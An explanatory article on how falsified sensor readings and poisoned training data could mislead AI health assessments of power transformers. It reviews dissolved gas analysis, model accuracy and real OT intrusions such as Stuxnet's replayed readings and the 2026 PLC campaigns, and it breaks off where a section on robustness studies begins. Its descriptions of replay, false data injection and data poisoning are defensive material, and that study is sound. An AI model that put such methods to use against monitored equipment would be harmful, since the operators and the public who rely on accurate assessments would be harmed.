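# Falsified sensor data as an attack on AI-assisted condition monitoring

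## How an AI health assessment is made, from sensor to recommendation

Condition monitoring means judging the health of equipment from measurements taken while it is in service. Utilities and plant owners use it for transformers, turbines, pumps and pipelines, and they increasingly use AI models for part of the judging. The model takes in sensor readings and inspection records and produces a health assessment, which may be a fault diagnosis, a health score or an estimate of remaining useful life (RUL), meaning how much longer the machine can run before it needs repair or replacement. An engineer then decides whether to leave the machine running, test it further or take it out of service.

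Sensor readings pass through several computers between the machine and the model, and someone with access to one of them could change the numbers. Falsified data are readings or records that a person has deliberately altered to misstate the condition of the equipment. Whether anyone would notice the change depends a good deal on how the assessment is made, and many owners know less about that than they could. Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand*, reports that utilities now use AI to rank maintenance work, and cites an expert who thinks most of them could not reconstruct what data such a system had received, what it did and why.

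A large power transformer is a convenient example because its main diagnostic test needs only a few numbers. The transformer's paper-wrapped windings sit in a tank of mineral oil, which insulates and cools them. When something inside overheats or sparks, the oil and paper break down into gases that dissolve in the oil.

### From the tank to the engineer

The assessment starts with an online gas monitor, a cabinet beside the transformer that draws a little oil from a valve on the tank, extracts the gases dissolved in it and measures the concentration of each in parts per million (ppm), typically every few hours. Extraction is difficult, and McGrail (2023), in *DGA monitor accuracy*, points out that the result depends on the extraction method, the handling of the gas, the sensor and the oil itself. Other sensors on the same transformer report temperature and load.

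The monitor passes its figures to a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer that reads sensors and drives equipment, or to a gateway, a device that translates between manufacturers' data formats. The PLC or gateway sends them to the utility's SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) system, which collects readings from many sites and shows them to operators in a control centre. Operators see and control the process on a screen called a human-machine interface (HMI), and a database keeps the history. PLCs, SCADA systems and HMIs all belong to operational technology (OT), the computers and networks that measure and control physical equipment. Intruders do reach this equipment. *Recent Cyber Attacks on US Infrastructure Underscore Vulnerability of Critical US Systems* (2024), from the US Cyber Threat Intelligence Integration Center (CTIIC), lists about three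 dozen attacks on it in five months.

The model receives a table of numbers from the database, each labelled with a time and a sensor. It also receives the transformer's age, design, repairs and past laboratory results from the utility's asset records. An engineer sees the model's output as a score, a coloured status or a place in a ranked list. The engineer can then take no action, order a laboratory sample, reduce the load, plan an outage, treat the oil or replace the unit.

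Unless someone has arranged to record it, nothing in that table shows how a reading got there. A value the monitor measured and one that someone altered at the gateway look the same in the database and on the HMI. Because the HMI and the model usually draw on the same data, an operator who checks the model's assessment against the screen learns little. A useful check needs an independent measurement, meaning one that reaches the reviewer by a route the suspect data did not take. For a transformer, this is normally an oil sample that a technician draws by hand and sends to a laboratory. It is still safer to get the report directly from the laboratory, since the copy in the asset records may be stored on the same systems as the suspect data.

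### What the dissolved gases indicate

Dissolved gas analysis (DGA) diagnoses a transformer from the gases that faults create in its oil. Some gases need more energy to form than others, so the mixture depends on the kind of fault. Adu-Gyamfi (2024) lists the gases usually paired with each fault in *Dissolved Gas Analysis-Based Power Transformer Fault Diagnosis Using Random Forest*, a bachelor's project from Ghana. Das and Grisaru (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Limits*, compiled the levels beside them in the table from the guides of the IEEE, the engineers' institute, and CIGRE, an international association of power-grid engineers.

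| Gas | Usual origin | IEEE 90% level (ppm) | IEEE 95% level (ppm) | CIGRE pre-failure level (ppm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen | Partial discharge, general electrical stress | 75–100 | 100–125 | 725 |
| Methane | Low-temperature overheating | 45–110 | 120–150 | 400 |
| Ethane | Moderate overheating | 30–150 | 150–200 | 900 |
| Ethylene | High-temperature overheating | 20–90 | 80–100 | 800 |
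| Acetylene | Arcing | 1–2 | 3–5 | 450 |

Engineers call the 90% level "typical" because 90% of the samples in a very large international collection fall below it. The IEEE gives ranges because the figure varies with the transformer's age and the ratio of oxygen to nitrogen in the oil. The CIGRE column is based on the histories of transformers that were approaching failure or had failed, and Das and Grisaru warn that owners who wait for those levels often miss the chance to intervene.

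None of these figures is a limit for a particular transformer. Das and Grisaru recommend setting a baseline for each unit from at least 30 to 90 days of steady service. They would have an engineer respond only when a gas stays above the unit's own 90th percentile for 7 to 14 days and its rate of rise confirms the change. The standards also give trend more weight than level, but they include a rate of rise without specifying how to calculate it. The choice matters because an alarm on the change over one day or one week amplifies noise and temperature effects. McGrail gives an example in which a monitor measured ethane every two hours and the last three points climbed steeply. The climb was natural variation, but McGrail notes that it could just as easily have been the start of a real fault.

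### One diagnosis on the Duval triangle

The levels raise suspicion, and the proportions between gases suggest a cause. The best-known way to judge proportions is the triangle of Michel Duval, of the Canadian research institute IREQ. It uses three gases and takes each as a percentage of their sum. Suppose the monitor reports methane at 120 ppm, ethylene at 60 and acetylene at 2. The sum is 182, and the shares are:

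- methane: 100 × 120 / 182 = 65.9%
- ethylene: 100 × 60 / 182 = 33.0%
- acetylene: 100 × 2 / 182 = 1.1%

The three shares fix one point inside a triangle that Duval divided into fault zones. With acetylene under 4%, the ethylene share determines the grade of overheating: below 20% the point lies in T1 (under 300 °C), from 20% to 50% in T2 (300 to 700 °C), and above 50% in T3 (over 700 °C). The other zones represent partial discharge (PD), low-energy discharge (D1), high-energy discharge (D2) and mixtures of thermal and electrical faults (DT). The example has 33.0% ethylene, so it lies in T2.

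*A Review of Faults Detectable by Gas-in-Oil Analysis in Transformers* (Duval, 2002) plotted faults that engineers had identified by opening transformers and inspecting them. Results in T3 generally corresponded to hot spots in the oil alone, while those in T1 and T2 corresponded to hot spots in the paper. Cases with carbonised paper tended to fall in or near T2. An engineer with the example reading would therefore suspect overheated paper insulation.

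The triangle, however, has no zone for a healthy transformer, so any three readings above zero produce a fault diagnosis. Das and Grisaru therefore would not apply it until an abnormal trend is confirmed, and they count its premature use among the causes of false diagnoses. In the example the levels are only mildly high. Methane, at 120 ppm, is at the first alarm level they suggest, while ethylene and acetylene are within the IEEE's typical ranges. A harmless cause also has to be ruled out, because Duval notes that some new oils release hydrogen and methane when they first warm up. Early in a transformer's life, this can put a result in T1 or T2 when nothing is wrong with the paper insulation. IEC's *Mineral oil-filled electrical equipment in service* (2022), the international standard on the subject, leaves the final decision to site knowledge and engineering judgement.

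### How far monitors and laboratories normally disagree

An auditor who compares an online reading with a laboratory sample should expect them to differ. According to McGrail, the standard for oil sampling allows a complete DGA system an error of up to 15%, and most laboratories meet that. CIGRE field trials found commercial online monitors with errors of 35% or more, and for some the average was closer to 50%. Das and Grisaru, citing CIGRE, report that online and laboratory results can differ systematically by more than 20 to 30% for individual gases, in either direction. No single international performance standard covers online monitors, so checking each device falls to its owner. CIGRE's *DGA monitoring systems* (2019) describes procedures for doing so.

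McGrail shows how to calculate the effect of such errors on a diagnosis. If a monitor with an accuracy of A% reports M ppm, the true value lies between 100M/(100 + A) and 100M/(100 − A). In the example above, an accuracy of 15% puts the true methane between 104 and 141 ppm and the true ethylene between 52 and 71 ppm. The ethylene share then ranges from about 27% to 40%, and the diagnosis remains T2. At 35%, the ranges widen to 89–185 ppm and 44–92 ppm, and the most extreme combinations give ethylene shares of 19% and just over 50%, which would change the diagnosis to T1 or T3. This diagnosis is fairly robust because the point lies near the middle of its zone. McGrail's own example is less robust, since a reading in D1 (sparking) could at 15% accuracy equally come from a transformer in D2 (arcing).

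A gap of 25% between monitor and laboratory is therefore not evidence of tampering, but a change in the gap is more informative. Suppose a utility's monitor has read methane about 20% below the laboratory in every paired result for three years. If the next pair shows 60% below, then either the sensor has deteriorated, the technician spoiled the sample, or someone changed a setting or the data. The engineer cannot identify the cause from the pair alone, but has reason to stop relying on the monitor for the time being. The monitor's own readings can be consistent and still wrong, since, as McGrail says, good repeatability may only reflect a steady error.

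### The kinds of model, and how well they do

AI tools differ in what they add to this process and in the data they depend on. A fault classifier takes one set of gas readings and returns the name of a fault, much as the triangle does, but it learns its boundaries from past cases. Adu-Gyamfi trained four common types of classifier on 589 records with confirmed faults. The best, a random forest (many decision trees that vote), was right on 83.8% of the records held back for testing, and a neural network was right on 70.9%. When Adu-Gyamfi ran the random forest, without retraining, on two independent collections of 1,748 and 1,679 samples from other utilities, theses and reference sets, its accuracy fell to 66.5% and 67.1%.

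A drop of 17 points with genuine data is large, and it comes from ordinary differences in transformer design, load, climate and instruments. Training on local data can recover part of the loss. *Feature-Weighted MMD-CORAL for Domain Adaptation in Power Transformer Fault Diagnosis* (Mahmoodiyan and Abbasi, 2025) adapted a model from 343 Egyptian and Indian samples to 140 cases from the database of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Ordinary adjustment, using 70% of the new cases for training, reached 85.7% accuracy. A method that also aligned the statistics of the two datasets reached 93.6%, but only 85.9% when 30% of the new cases were used for training. With 140 cases, a percentage point is one or two transformers at most, so the ranking of methods is less reliable than the general lesson that accuracy on one fleet is a poor guide to accuracy on another.

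Very high figures need the same care. Garifullin, Rakhmankulov and Galiev (2026), in *Condition Diagnosis of Oil-Filled Transformers Based on Online DGA Data*, report over 99% in offline tests for one type of neural network. When they fed live data from 40 transformers to their models on limited computing hardware, that type did not run stably, and only a simpler type did.

An anomaly detector learns what normal data look like and flags whatever departs from them, without naming a fault as a classifier does. Anomaly detectors are useful because they can flag problems early. *Artificial Intelligence and Classical Methods in DGA Interpretation* (Pirker, Darmann and colleagues, 2026) describes a real transformer with a developing fault. AI models picked up small joint changes in several gases before the established thresholds caught the fault at a fairly advanced stage. This is a single case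 from a paper with a co-author at the Austrian grid operator, and it does not show how often the same models would flag a healthy unit.

A health index combines data on gases, oil quality, paper condition, age and load into one score, which a utility can use to rank its fleet. A single strange reading may hardly change the score, so a reviewer looking for false data needs to see the components.

Predictors of a transformer's remaining useful life (RUL) often start from temperature, since heat ages the insulating paper. The IEEE's loading guide gives the ageing rate as exp(15000/383 − 15000/(T + 273)), where T is the temperature in °C of the hottest point of the winding. At 110 °C the rate is 1, so an hour of service uses up an hour of insulation life; at 117 °C it is about 2. A temperature estimate that had drifted 7 °C too low would roughly halve the ageing that the model counts. No gas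 reading would show the mistake directly, so checking only the gas monitor does not verify the RUL estimate.

Language-model assistants retrieve passages from inspection logs, work orders or manuals and write an answer, a summary or a recommendation. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a research body that serves utilities, has built a chatbot that answers technical questions from its reference books and a language tool that sorts circuit-breaker maintenance records into categories. EPRI's *Substations Asset Data Analytics* describes a project that aims to combine maintenance and failure histories, images and online-monitor data into condition assessments. Each source added to such a system brings more records that somebody has to be able to vouch for.

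EPRI trained AI models and compared them with its Power Transformer Expert System, a program of explicit rules. EPRI's *Transmission Asset Management Analytics (P34)* reports that, on a large US utility's fleet, a hybrid of the two detected high-risk units better and raised fewer false alarms than either alone. EPRI planned to deliver the hybrid as software in 2026. The rules also let an engineer trace a result back to the readings behind it, which is harder with a neural network.

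The decisions at the end of the chain can be as large as replacing a transformer. POWER's *Using Periodic DGA Monitoring to Guide Transformer Asset Decisions* (2026) describes how Duke Energy used a trailer-mounted gas monitor to track a failing 1969 transformer and plan its replacement before an emergency outage. A trailer like this could also provide an independent measurement if it were parked beside a transformer that already has a fixed monitor and sent its readings by a separate route.

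### Falsified data and faulty sensors

Falsified data can enter at different points, which call for different remedies. Researchers use the term false data injection for replacing or altering measurements before they reach the system that uses them. The model may then work correctly and still give a wrong assessment, because the measurements don't describe the real transformer. Replay is a special case in which someone records genuine readings and later presents them as current. Each reading is plausible on its own because it did come from the transformer, and only the time is wrong.

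Data poisoning happens earlier, in the data a model learns from. If training records contain wrong fault labels or altered readings, the model can keep misjudging genuine measurements until somebody corrects the records and retrains it. A unit's gas baseline can be corrupted in the same way, since it also comes from past data. Das and Grisaru describe an accidental case in which mixing laboratory and online values, without correcting for the difference between them, makes the baseline appear to drift. False entries in an inspection log can corrupt a model that learns from the log, or distort the assessment of a machine if the model uses the log as input.

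Sensor faults, by contrast, have accidental physical causes. A detector loses calibration and drifts, a pump in the monitor fails and the reading freezes, or a loose connection adds noise. A false value affects the model in the same way whatever its origin, and several defences catch both faults and attacks. Investigation helps to tell them apart. A faulty sensor usually disagrees with related sensors, because nothing has adjusted their readings to match, and replacing it fixes the problem. If a technician replaces the monitor and its readings still disagree with the laboratory results, the cause probably lies further along the data path, in a wrong scaling factor, a software error or a deliberate change. An innocent explanation is still more likely in most plants, but the engineer now knows which computers to examine.

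### A failing transformer rated healthy, a healthy one rated failing

An assessment that rates a failing transformer as healthy can mean that nobody intervenes before the unit fails in service, causing an outage and possibly a fire. Rating a healthy transformer as failing can lead the owner to pay for an unnecessary outage or replacement and lose capacity that the grid may have needed.

The accuracy figures above do not measure either harm. Adu-Gyamfi's six classes and the five of Mahmoodiyan and Abbasi are all faults, and every record in their data comes from a faulty transformer. A classifier of that kind cannot rate a unit healthy. In a working system, another component, usually an alarm threshold or an anomaly detector, has to decide whether there is a fault to classify, and a false all-clear would come from that component. *Early detection of power transformer faults using dissolved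 gas analysis* (Malesa, 2026) is one exception. Its classifiers include a "normal" class and work on online data from four transformers at Kusile Power Station in South Africa. An auditor of any such system might first ask which component can report a unit as healthy and which readings that component relies on.

False alarms also do indirect damage. Das and Grisaru describe control rooms where frequent nuisance alarms have reduced the staff's trust in the monitors, and others where staff have set thresholds so high that they miss early faults. In both cases, false alarms about healthy transformers lead staff to miss problems in failing ones, even without an attacker.

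A false warning is also more likely to be discovered than a false all-clear, because it gives staff a reason to check. Das and Grisaru advise laboratory testing of a properly drawn sample before any major step such as an outage or a replacement, and a healthy transformer should pass. Sampling can be risky, and McGrail mentions a transformer that failed while staff were taking samples. He recommends sampling remotely or with the power off when the suspected fault is severe. A false all-clear prompts no such test, so it is likely to go undiscovered until the next scheduled sample or until the transformer fails. The wait for that sample is longer if the utility has extended its sampling interval because it trusts the online monitor.

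## What intruders have done to readings in real incidents

An intruder who reaches operational technology can interfere with its readings in two ways. In a loss of view, the intruder cuts the readings off, so that the screen freezes or the controller rejects the operator's password. Staff usually notice because something has stopped working. In a manipulation of view, the intruder leaves the screens running but makes them show false readings that look normal. Both terms come from ATT&CK, a catalogue of attack techniques that the US research organisation MITRE maintains.

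Most of the well-documented incidents, including nearly all of the attacks on American water systems in July 2026, were losses of view, meaning that operators could no longer see the readings. The evidence that intruders falsified readings is strong for Stuxnet, which came to light in 2010, and weaker for an attack on a Ukrainian heating company in 2024 and a campaign against US utilities in 2026.

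### Stuxnet and the Lviv heating attack

Stuxnet was malware that damaged centrifuges at Natanz, an Iranian plant that enriches uranium by spinning it as a gas. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013), an analysis of the code by the control-system security consultant Ralph Langner, describes an early version that attacked the system that protects the centrifuges from excessive pressure. This version recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor values and fed them to the control room in a loop while the real pressure rose. A later version attacked the speed of the rotors.

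The malware reached the controllers through the computers that engineers used to program them, and it ran on the controllers themselves. Any screen, alarm or database that took data from those controllers would therefore have received the recording.

The Belarusian antivirus company VirusBlokAda, rather than the plant's operators, discovered Stuxnet in June 2010 while investigating a customer's computers in Iran that kept restarting. The security firm Symantec later traced an early version to 2007 or before. Before the discovery, international inspectors counting the centrifuges at Natanz had seen workers remove an unusual number of them, and the Institute for Science and International Security, a US think tank, estimated the losses at about 1,000. The inspectors' count was independent of the falsified readings, but nobody then knew that the two conflicted. A search of the stored data might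 also have caught the replay, because real pressure readings contain random noise and long stretches of them do not repeat exactly.

The evidence that Stuxnet falsified readings is very good, since several teams have examined its code. The claim that this deceived the staff at Natanz is an inference from the code and from how long the damage went unexplained. Journalists have widely reported that the United States and Israel built Stuxnet, but neither government has officially acknowledged it.

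In January 2024 an attack on a district heating company in Lviv, Ukraine, left more than 600 apartment buildings without heat for almost two days in freezing weather. The industrial security firm Dragos described the malware that July in *Impact of FrostyGoop ICS Malware on Connected OT Systems*. According to Dragos, the attackers made the heating controllers report inaccurate measurements, which made the heating system run incorrectly. They also prevented the company's staff from monitoring the controllers.

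The loss of heat was obvious without a sophisticated detector. The better opportunity to detect the intrusion came earlier, because Dragos thinks the intruders may have entered through an internet-facing router about nine months before. The account comes only from Dragos, which had details from Ukraine's security service. It does not give the false values, so an outsider cannot judge whether an experienced engineer would have found them plausible.

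### Incidents that were not false data injection

Research papers on false data injection often begin with a list of real attacks, and some wrongly include the Ukrainian blackout of 2015 and the North American blackout of 2003.

On 23 December 2015 intruders cut the power to about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian distribution companies. They had been inside the companies' networks for at least six months and had stolen the credentials that staff used for remote access. E-ISAC, the power industry's information-sharing centre, and the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, reconstructed the attack in *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016). The intruders opened circuit breakers through the companies' own control systems, and some operators watched the cursor move across the screen without being able to stop it. They also disabled communication with substations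 and erased workstations. Crews restored the power by hand in one to six hours. The operators lost the ability to monitor and control the grid, but the breakers shown as open on their screens really had opened. In 2020 US prosecutors charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack.

The US–Canada task force that investigated the 2003 blackout found no evidence that malicious actors had caused or contributed to it. It traced the blackout to failures that included an alarm system that had stopped without the operators' knowledge. Neither event therefore supports the claim, which often follows lists of such incidents, that false data have already brought down power grids.

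Some intruders want the staff to notice them. In November 2023 a group calling itself CyberAv3ngers began breaking into Israeli-made Unitronics controllers, many of them at water utilities. The US government ties the group to Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC). *IRGC Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit PLCs in Multiple Sectors* (2023), a joint government advisory, describes devices that were open to the internet and still had their default passwords. The intruders replaced the normal display with an image that, according to the FBI, called all equipment made in Israel a legal target. *Iranian Cyber Av3ngers Compromise Unitronics Systems*, by the security firm Secureworks, relays reports that the group also shut down a pump on a drinking-water supply line at Aliquippa, Pennsylvania.

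The slogan exposed the break-in at once, but it was not the only change. *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), by the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), counts at least 75 compromised devices. The group had replaced valid control programs with its own code, which the agencies were still seeing in July 2026. An owner who restored only the display in 2023 could have left the altered program running.

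Poland's energy sector suffered a more destructive attack on 29 December 2025. The targets included some 30 wind and solar sites and a combined heat and power plant that serves almost half a million people. According to CERT Polska, the national incident-response team, the attackers damaged the equipment that connects the wind and solar sites to the grid operator. The operator could no longer monitor or control those sites remotely, although they kept generating electricity. At the heat and power plant, security software blocked the attackers' data-wiping program, and the heat supply continued. The public accounts do not describe any false readings. Analysts disagree about which Russian group was responsible. CERT Polska found that the attackers' infrastructure overlapped with that of a group some firms call Berserk Bear, whereas the antivirus company ESET attributed the wiping program to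 Sandworm with medium confidence.

### The 2026 advisory: altered displays and disabled alarms

The strongest recent evidence of false readings at utilities comes from advisory AA26-097A, in which the FBI, CISA and several other agencies revisited the 2023 attacks. They published it on 7 April 2026 and expanded it on 22 July. The agencies report, from their work with victims, that an Iranian-affiliated group had been disrupting PLCs in local government, water and energy organisations since at least March. A few of the victims suffered operational disruption and financial loss.

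In the April version, the FBI and CISA reported that the intruders had copied PLC project files, which hold a controller's program and settings, and had manipulated data on HMI and SCADA displays. In the July version, they added that the intruders had modified and deleted parts of the programs. Some of these changes disabled critical shutdown and alarm logic, so a process could enter an unsafe condition without alerting its operators. The agencies also expanded the list of targeted manufacturers from Rockwell Automation to include Schneider Electric and Siemens.

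The FBI analysed an altered project file that intruders had loaded onto a PLC at one US victim. The file kept the program's normal function for the equipment downstream, but added instructions that overrode the ones keeping the process within safe limits. This is probably the most useful detail in the advisory for an auditor, because a plant that operates correctly on the day of an inspection may still be running an altered program.

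Kurt Gaudette, who heads intelligence at Dragos, described the effect of this kind of tampering: "Operators see normal displays. No alerts fire" (quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, *Several states report cyberattacks as spy agencies suspect Iran is targeting water*, 2026). This is a fair summary of the danger, but it is more definite than the advisory. The FBI and CISA confirm altered displays and disabled alarms, but they do not describe what the altered displays showed. An intruder who puts a slogan on a screen has also altered the display, but does not deceive the operator. It is unknown whether any victim believed a plausible false reading.

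The advisory also omits the victims' names and number, how long any false display lasted, and what first raised suspicion. The earliest internet address that the agencies associate with the group dates from January 2025, more than a year before the first disruption they describe, but that does not mean any victim's readings were false from then on.

The intruders connected over the internet to PLCs that the owners had left exposed and poorly secured, using the kind of engineering software that plant staff use. The agencies advise owners to compare the program on each controller with a known good copy, which is the check most likely to have caught the altered file at that one victim.

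### July 2026: operators locked out

A different pattern of attacks began on Sunday 26 July, four days after the agencies updated the advisory. That day and the next, attackers struck more than 30 water systems in Minnesota, and other states soon reported the same trouble. By 30 July, when the FBI and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued the alert *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026), utilities in at least seven states had reported incidents. SC Media's *Over 100 US water utilities had cyberattacks in July, says CISA* mentions earlier reports of incidents in 12 states.

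Food Manufacturing's *Water System PLCs Flooded by Cyber Attacks* (2026) quotes CISA's later total for the month as "over 100 internet-exposed systems" in the water and wastewater sector. Headlines reported this as more than 100 utilities. That may be right, but a "system" could also be a single exposed installation, and one city can have many. In Plymouth, Minnesota, for example, officials found compromised PLCs at two water towers and 14 sewage pumping stations, according to *OT Cybersecurity Experts Call for More Controls, Grants* (2026), published by ASIS, the security professionals' association.

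The attackers mostly changed passwords and network settings on the controllers, which locked out the owners. The FBI and EPA describe the result as a loss of view and, in some cases, a loss of function in the connected equipment. Some utilities reported loss of pressure or flooding. Low pressure in a water main is a health risk because untreated groundwater can seep in. US officials say in *Sweeping cyberattack on water systems in multiple states has officials on edge* (Lyngaas, 2026) that some utilities issued boil-water notices and took their systems offline to run them by hand.

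The harm to a utility depended partly on what the PLC did. If it controlled a pump, the pump could stop, but if it only monitored equipment, the equipment might keep running while nobody received data on it. That loss of data matters most for condition monitoring, and it can look harmless because the water keeps flowing or the transformer keeps carrying its load. In Plymouth, crews disconnected the devices from the cellular network and ran the system manually. Communications were back by Tuesday afternoon, and the city reported no effect on water levels or quality.

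At least one incident went beyond the usual lockout. One organisation told the FBI that it had found altered project files after noticing that the control programs at several of its sites did not match. A password reset would not have revealed or repaired the change, so a utility that only regained access would not know whether its readings and alarms still came from the original program. The FBI and EPA do not say what the altered programs did.

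According to CISA, the attackers commonly reached PLCs that were connected directly to a cellular modem. Monitoring equipment at an unstaffed substation or pumping station may use the same kind of link. The FBI and EPA found that outside contractors had set up similar network arrangements at several victims, and they note that one weak arrangement could expose many customers. In the July version of the advisory, the FBI and CISA warn that companies that monitor equipment remotely may not be fully aware of the threat. A utility that buys condition monitoring as a service therefore cannot establish that it is safe by inspecting only its own network.

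### How Braham noticed

Braham, a Minnesota city of about 1,700 people, is one of the few July victims whose experience is public in any detail. On the Monday morning, an operator found that the pump at the treatment plant was not working, McLaughlin (2026) reports for NPR in *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front*. ASIS, citing CBS News, reports that public works staff noticed a malfunction in the well that supplies the city's water tower. The city said the attackers had shut down the controls for both the well and the treatment plant, according to the Associated Press' *Cyberattacks on Minnesota water systems investigated as officials warn about Iranian hackers* (2026).

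The accounts of the recovery also differ slightly. McLaughlin writes that workers took manual control of the pump and restored the flow in a couple of hours. ASIS puts the time at 90 minutes, during which staff cut off the compromised system, loaded a backup and got the plant running again. These steps may all have been part of the same repair. Meanwhile, the city asked residents to use less water and supplied them from the tower, which usually holds enough for two days.

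In every account, staff noticed that equipment had stopped and then looked for the cause. They learned that it was a cyberattack later, when they spoke to the state's IT teams. No account mentions a security alarm or makes clear whether the operator first saw the fault at the pump or on a screen. The incident in Clayton County, outside Atlanta, began similarly, when staff detected a pump station failure in the middle of the night.

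Braham's experience is encouraging about loss of view but gives little reassurance about falsified data. A stopped pump is hard to miss, and the tower gave the staff time to respond. An overheating transformer winding gives almost no outward sign while the unit carries its load. The people responsible for it may also be a hundred kilometres away, so utilities cannot count on noticing the problem as Braham's staff did.

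### What Unit 42 added in November

Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, worked with the product security team at Siemens on *The Evolution of CyberAv3ngers Water and Wastewater Systems Targeting* (30 November 2026). The paper traces how CyberAv3ngers moved from defacing screens in 2023 to manipulating safety controls, with targets in water, wastewater and energy in the United States and the United Kingdom.

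The new evidence is mostly about preparation. IntelFusions' *CyberAv3ngers pre-positioned servers to hit water PLCs* (2026) summarises how the group spent 18 months renting and rotating servers that ran commercial engineering software. Unit 42 thinks the group needed no custom malware and that its connections could have resembled an authorised engineer's work. A defence that looks only for malicious software could miss such an intrusion, so a controller change with no matching work order would be a better clue. Siemens found no unknown flaws in its products, and the weakness was that owners had left the controllers exposed.

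Unit 42's researchers cite CISA for the claims that safety logic was altered or alarms degraded, so Unit 42 does not independently confirm those claims. Its own data confirm activity earlier in the attack chain. ThreatRoundup's *CyberAv3ngers Built an 18-Month Toolkit to Rewire US Water PLCs* (2026) lists a one-day scan that touched 16 organisations in November 2025 and exchanges with state-government and academic networks in the United States in March 2026. Unit 42 does not report that any water became unsafe.

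Unit 42 calls the campaign sustained. The infrastructure in its report dates from January 2025 to July 2026, so the findings mainly add background on attacks that the agencies had already described. Some coverage, such as *Iran-linked hackers renew targeting of water, energy utilities* (Geller, 2026), describes a new campaign, which could give the impression of another wave of attacks in the autumn.

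### How certain the attribution is

The agencies assess that the group behind the campaign in the advisory is affiliated with Iran. They have access to victims and intelligence, but they have not published all the evidence for this judgement. They mention CyberAv3ngers as the group behind similar earlier activity but do not name it as the group behind this campaign, whereas Unit 42 does.

Attribution of the July lockouts is less settled. The FBI and EPA refer only to "malicious cyber actors". Minnesota's IT agency saw similarities in timing and technology but had not determined whether one culprit was behind all the incidents there. US intelligence officials told reporters that Iran was likely responsible for the Minnesota attacks, but the agencies had reached no definite conclusion, and President Trump rejected this and blamed Minnesota. An anonymous expert told McLaughlin that intelligence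 linked the attacks to the IRGC. No Iranian group had claimed them by mid-August. At the end of August, when CISA published its count, TechRadar's *CISA says over 100 US water systems were targeted in July* still described the attribution as uncertain.

The timing and choice of target fit Iran, which was at war with the United States, but many other people could also have broken into exposed controllers with weak or missing passwords. The methods also differed, since the advisory describes intruders who altered programs and displays, while most of the July victims were only locked out. Iranian involvement in July seems probable, but the lockouts are not further proof that displays were falsified.

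### What a health assessment would have received

The incidents above are attacks on controllers, screens and alarms, and the public accounts of them do not describe false readings causing errors in an AI assessment of equipment health. Neither the advisory nor the FBI and EPA's alert mentions condition-monitoring software. This is weak evidence that no such errors occurred, because crews trying to restart a pump have little reason to check a maintenance model's output from that week, and the expert Wilden cites doubts that most utilities could reconstruct it.

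At Natanz, a model connected to the plant's database would have received the recorded values and would have had no reason to rate the centrifuges as abnormal. In the 2026 campaign, what a model would have received depends on where the intruders changed the data, which the FBI and CISA do not specify. If they changed only what the HMI displayed, the database may have kept the true readings, and a model's disagreement with the screen would have been a valuable warning. If they changed the values in the PLC, the screen and the model would both have been wrong, with no disagreement between them. A disagreement between the model and the screen is worth investigating before anyone dismisses it as a model error.

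Disabling an alarm may leave the readings themselves true. A model that judges the readings directly could then notice a problem that the disabled alarm misses. It could not do so if it used the alarm's status as an input or ran only when an alarm was active.

Loss of view can also mislead a model if the software hides the gap. Suppose a transformer's gas monitor reports every four hours and loses its connection for two days, so the database is missing 12 readings. If the software fills each gap with the last value received, the record contains 13 identical readings in a row for every gas. The calculated rate of rise is zero, and the transformer looks stable even though no new readings have arrived for two days. An auditor can search for such runs, since a working monitor rarely reports identical figures for every gas 13 times in a row. The model's output should also show the age of the latest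 genuine reading, so that the engineer does not mistake a two-day-old assessment for a current one.

### The incidents compared

| Incident | Readings | What operators saw | How long it lasted | What exposed it | Evidence and attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet, Iran, found 2010 | Falsified by replay | Recorded normal values | Unknown; an early version dates from 2007 or before | An antivirus company examining faulty computers | Code well studied, effect on staff inferred; reports point to the US and Israel |
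| Ukraine, December 2015 | Lost | Breakers opening, then no control | Outages of one to six hours | Visible immediately | Strong; US charged Russian officers |
| Unitronics controllers, from November 2023 | Lost | A political slogan | Not public; altered code still present in 2026 | The slogan | Strong; US agencies name an IRGC-affiliated group |
| Lviv heating, January 2024 | Falsified, and also lost | No monitoring of the controllers | Almost two days | Loss of heat | Mainly Dragos; no group named |
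| Polish energy sites, December 2025 | Lost | No contact with wind and solar sites | Not established | Lost contact; security software at the heat plant | Strong on effects; analysts disagree on which Russian group |
| Advisory AA26-097A, from March 2026 | Displays altered, alarms disabled | Altered data of unknown plausibility, missing alarms | Not public | Not public | FBI and CISA, from work with unnamed victims; assessed as Iranian-affiliated |
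| US water systems, July 2026 | Mostly lost; programs altered at one or more organisations | Lockouts and stopped equipment | About two hours in Braham, up to two days in Plymouth | Failed pumps, lost contact, a comparison between sites | FBI and EPA and CISA; Iran suspected, not formally named |

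## Measuring how far false readings change a model's verdict

No public account of an intrusion shows how falsified readings affected an AI health assessment, so the evidence comes from experiments. In a robustness study, researchers test a trained model on genuine data, alter some of the readings and test it again. They usually make the alterations only in a copy of a public dataset. Accuracy might be 90% before the alterations and 55% after.

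Such pairs are easy to quote and hard to compare. Before relying on one, a reader should ask five questions:

- **Which model, and which data?** The data may come from a simulator, a laboratory rig or a working machine, and the model's accuracy on genuine data may be far better than the owner's own system achieves.
- **Which readings changed, by how much and for how long?** The size should be in units that an engineer can compare with the sensor's normal scatter.
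- **What did the researchers assume the attacker knew?** It could be the whole model, only its inputs and outputs, or only some similar data.
- **Was anything checking the data?** If no detector was running, the study shows what the model does with false readings but not whether they would have reached it unnoticed.
- **What kind of error followed?** A missed fault, a false alarm and a wrong fault type have different consequences, and one accuracy figure covers all three.

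### Three altered sensors out of 21

The study that later papers on remaining useful life (RUL) models cite most often is an early one, *False Data Injection Attacks in Internet of Things and Deep Learning* (Mode, Calyam and Hoque, 2019). It used C-MAPSS, a NASA dataset of simulated aircraft engines that run until they develop a fault. Each engine has 21 sensors, and one cycle represents a flight hour. The study trained three kinds of neural network to predict RUL. The GRU and the LSTM read the data in sequence and carry a memory forward, while the CNN detects patterns in stretches of data.

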